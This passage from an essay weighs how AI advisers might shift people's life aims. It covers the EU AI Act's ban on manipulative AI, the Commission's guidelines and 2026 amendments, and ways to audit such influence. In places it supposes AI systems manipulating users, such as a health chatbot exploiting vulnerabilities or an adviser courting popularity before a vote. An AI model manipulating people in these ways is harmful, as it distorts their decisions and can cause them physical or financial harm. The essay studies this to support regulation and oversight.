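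A defender of the company can fairly say that the same applies to every upbringing. The girl in the one-tradition village learned from its customs how to judge them, and customs that people learn to love are the ones likely to last, so her approval doesn't vindicate the village either. But an adviser, unlike a custom, might make itself more popular because a vote is coming. Judging either influence requires evidence that it didn't produce, such as the opinions of people who grew up elsewhere, or whether farms earn what the adviser said they would.

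### The European Union's rule on manipulation

The most direct attempt to put some of this into law is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI practice if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
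3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" broadly, so a system can meet the second condition even if no human meant it to manipulate anyone. It might have learned manipulative techniques from its training texts or from the approval of people rating its answers. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot intended to encourage healthy living. If it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them might well have a heart attack as a result, the prohibition can apply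 whatever the provider intended.

The Commission exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also considers whether the provider could have foreseen the harm. So in practice, much depends on whether the provider took reasonable care, which is close to Thompson's test for ignorance.

The Act has a provision for each of the four steps. It makes the companies that supply and use AI systems answerable for them. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, and national authorities investigate. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized", so Thompson's problem could reappear among the regulators.

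The rule also avoids relying on a person's later approval, which can be misleading, because it compares her decision with the one she would have made without the technique.

But the prohibition leaves out most of what an AI adviser might do to people's aims. It does not cover lawful persuasion. Nor does it cover a leaning that comes from honest answers, because these involve no prohibited technique. The main harms that the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A woman who would have become a nurse, but farms contentedly and earns a decent living, has suffered none of them. The Commission does count effects on how people form beliefs, and it considers the number of people affected when judging how serious a harm is. But it also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If a million school-leavers consult an adviser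 that moves 3 percent of them towards farming, it changes 30,000 lives, perhaps without harming anyone in the required sense. Because the fines are so large, the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation withdrew nothing already in force. It added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

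The new bans show another way to deal with unintended results, although they don't concern people's aims. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a company that supplies a system violates them if the system's purpose is to make abusive material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Those who use the system violate the bans only if they use it for that purpose. If legislators wrote a similar test for large shifts in people's aims, a company that had measured a shift could not call it unforeseeable. Legislators would still have to decide which shifts are bad, which is much harder than recognizing an abusive image.

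Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports plans for a further list of prohibited designs. Such a list can help against known tricks, but a company could avoid every trick on it and still have an adviser that favours farming.

### What an audit could find

An auditor can start by writing to the adviser as 1,000 invented school-leavers with the same grades and interests but different families, and counting how often it recommends staying on the land. She could repeat this after every update and ask other companies' models the same questions. The test is cheap and needs little help from the company. It shows what the adviser tends to recommend, but not whether anyone follows its advice.

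To measure the effect on people, she would need the company's cooperation. She could then randomly give half of a group of school-leavers the current adviser and the other half a version that presents careers in random order, and ask them all a year later what they want to do. If the true rates in the two halves were 40 and 43 percent, she would need about 4,200 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. For a one-point difference, she would need about 38,000 in each half. A company with millions of users could easily run such a study, which would be impossible in a village.

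Researchers can rarely run a randomized experiment on a culture, because nobody can cancel the festival for a random half of the village's girls. They have to look for accidental differences in exposure, such as the patchy television signal that let Enikolopov and colleagues study Russian voters. A designer's influence is easier to measure because somebody can change it at will, which is also why it is worrying.

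A published record could supply what experiments can't by stating, for each update, what the company changed, who approved it, what effects on users they expected and what they found afterwards. It could also list known leanings that the company decided to keep, and why. This would make it harder for the company to claim later that an effect was an accident, or that nobody in particular had decided to keep it. The company would still be writing its own record, so Thompson's overseers would need access to the underlying data and an income that doesn't depend on the company.

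Neither an audit nor a record can establish whether a shift towards farming is good or bad. They can help with the problem of approval if the villagers write down, before adopting an adviser, what would make them regret it. They might list half the young people giving up a plan they had held for years, or nobody under thirty being able to explain why anyone leaves. Ten years later, they may think their old worries were foolish, but they would at least have to say so with the list in front of them, and someone from another village could read it too.
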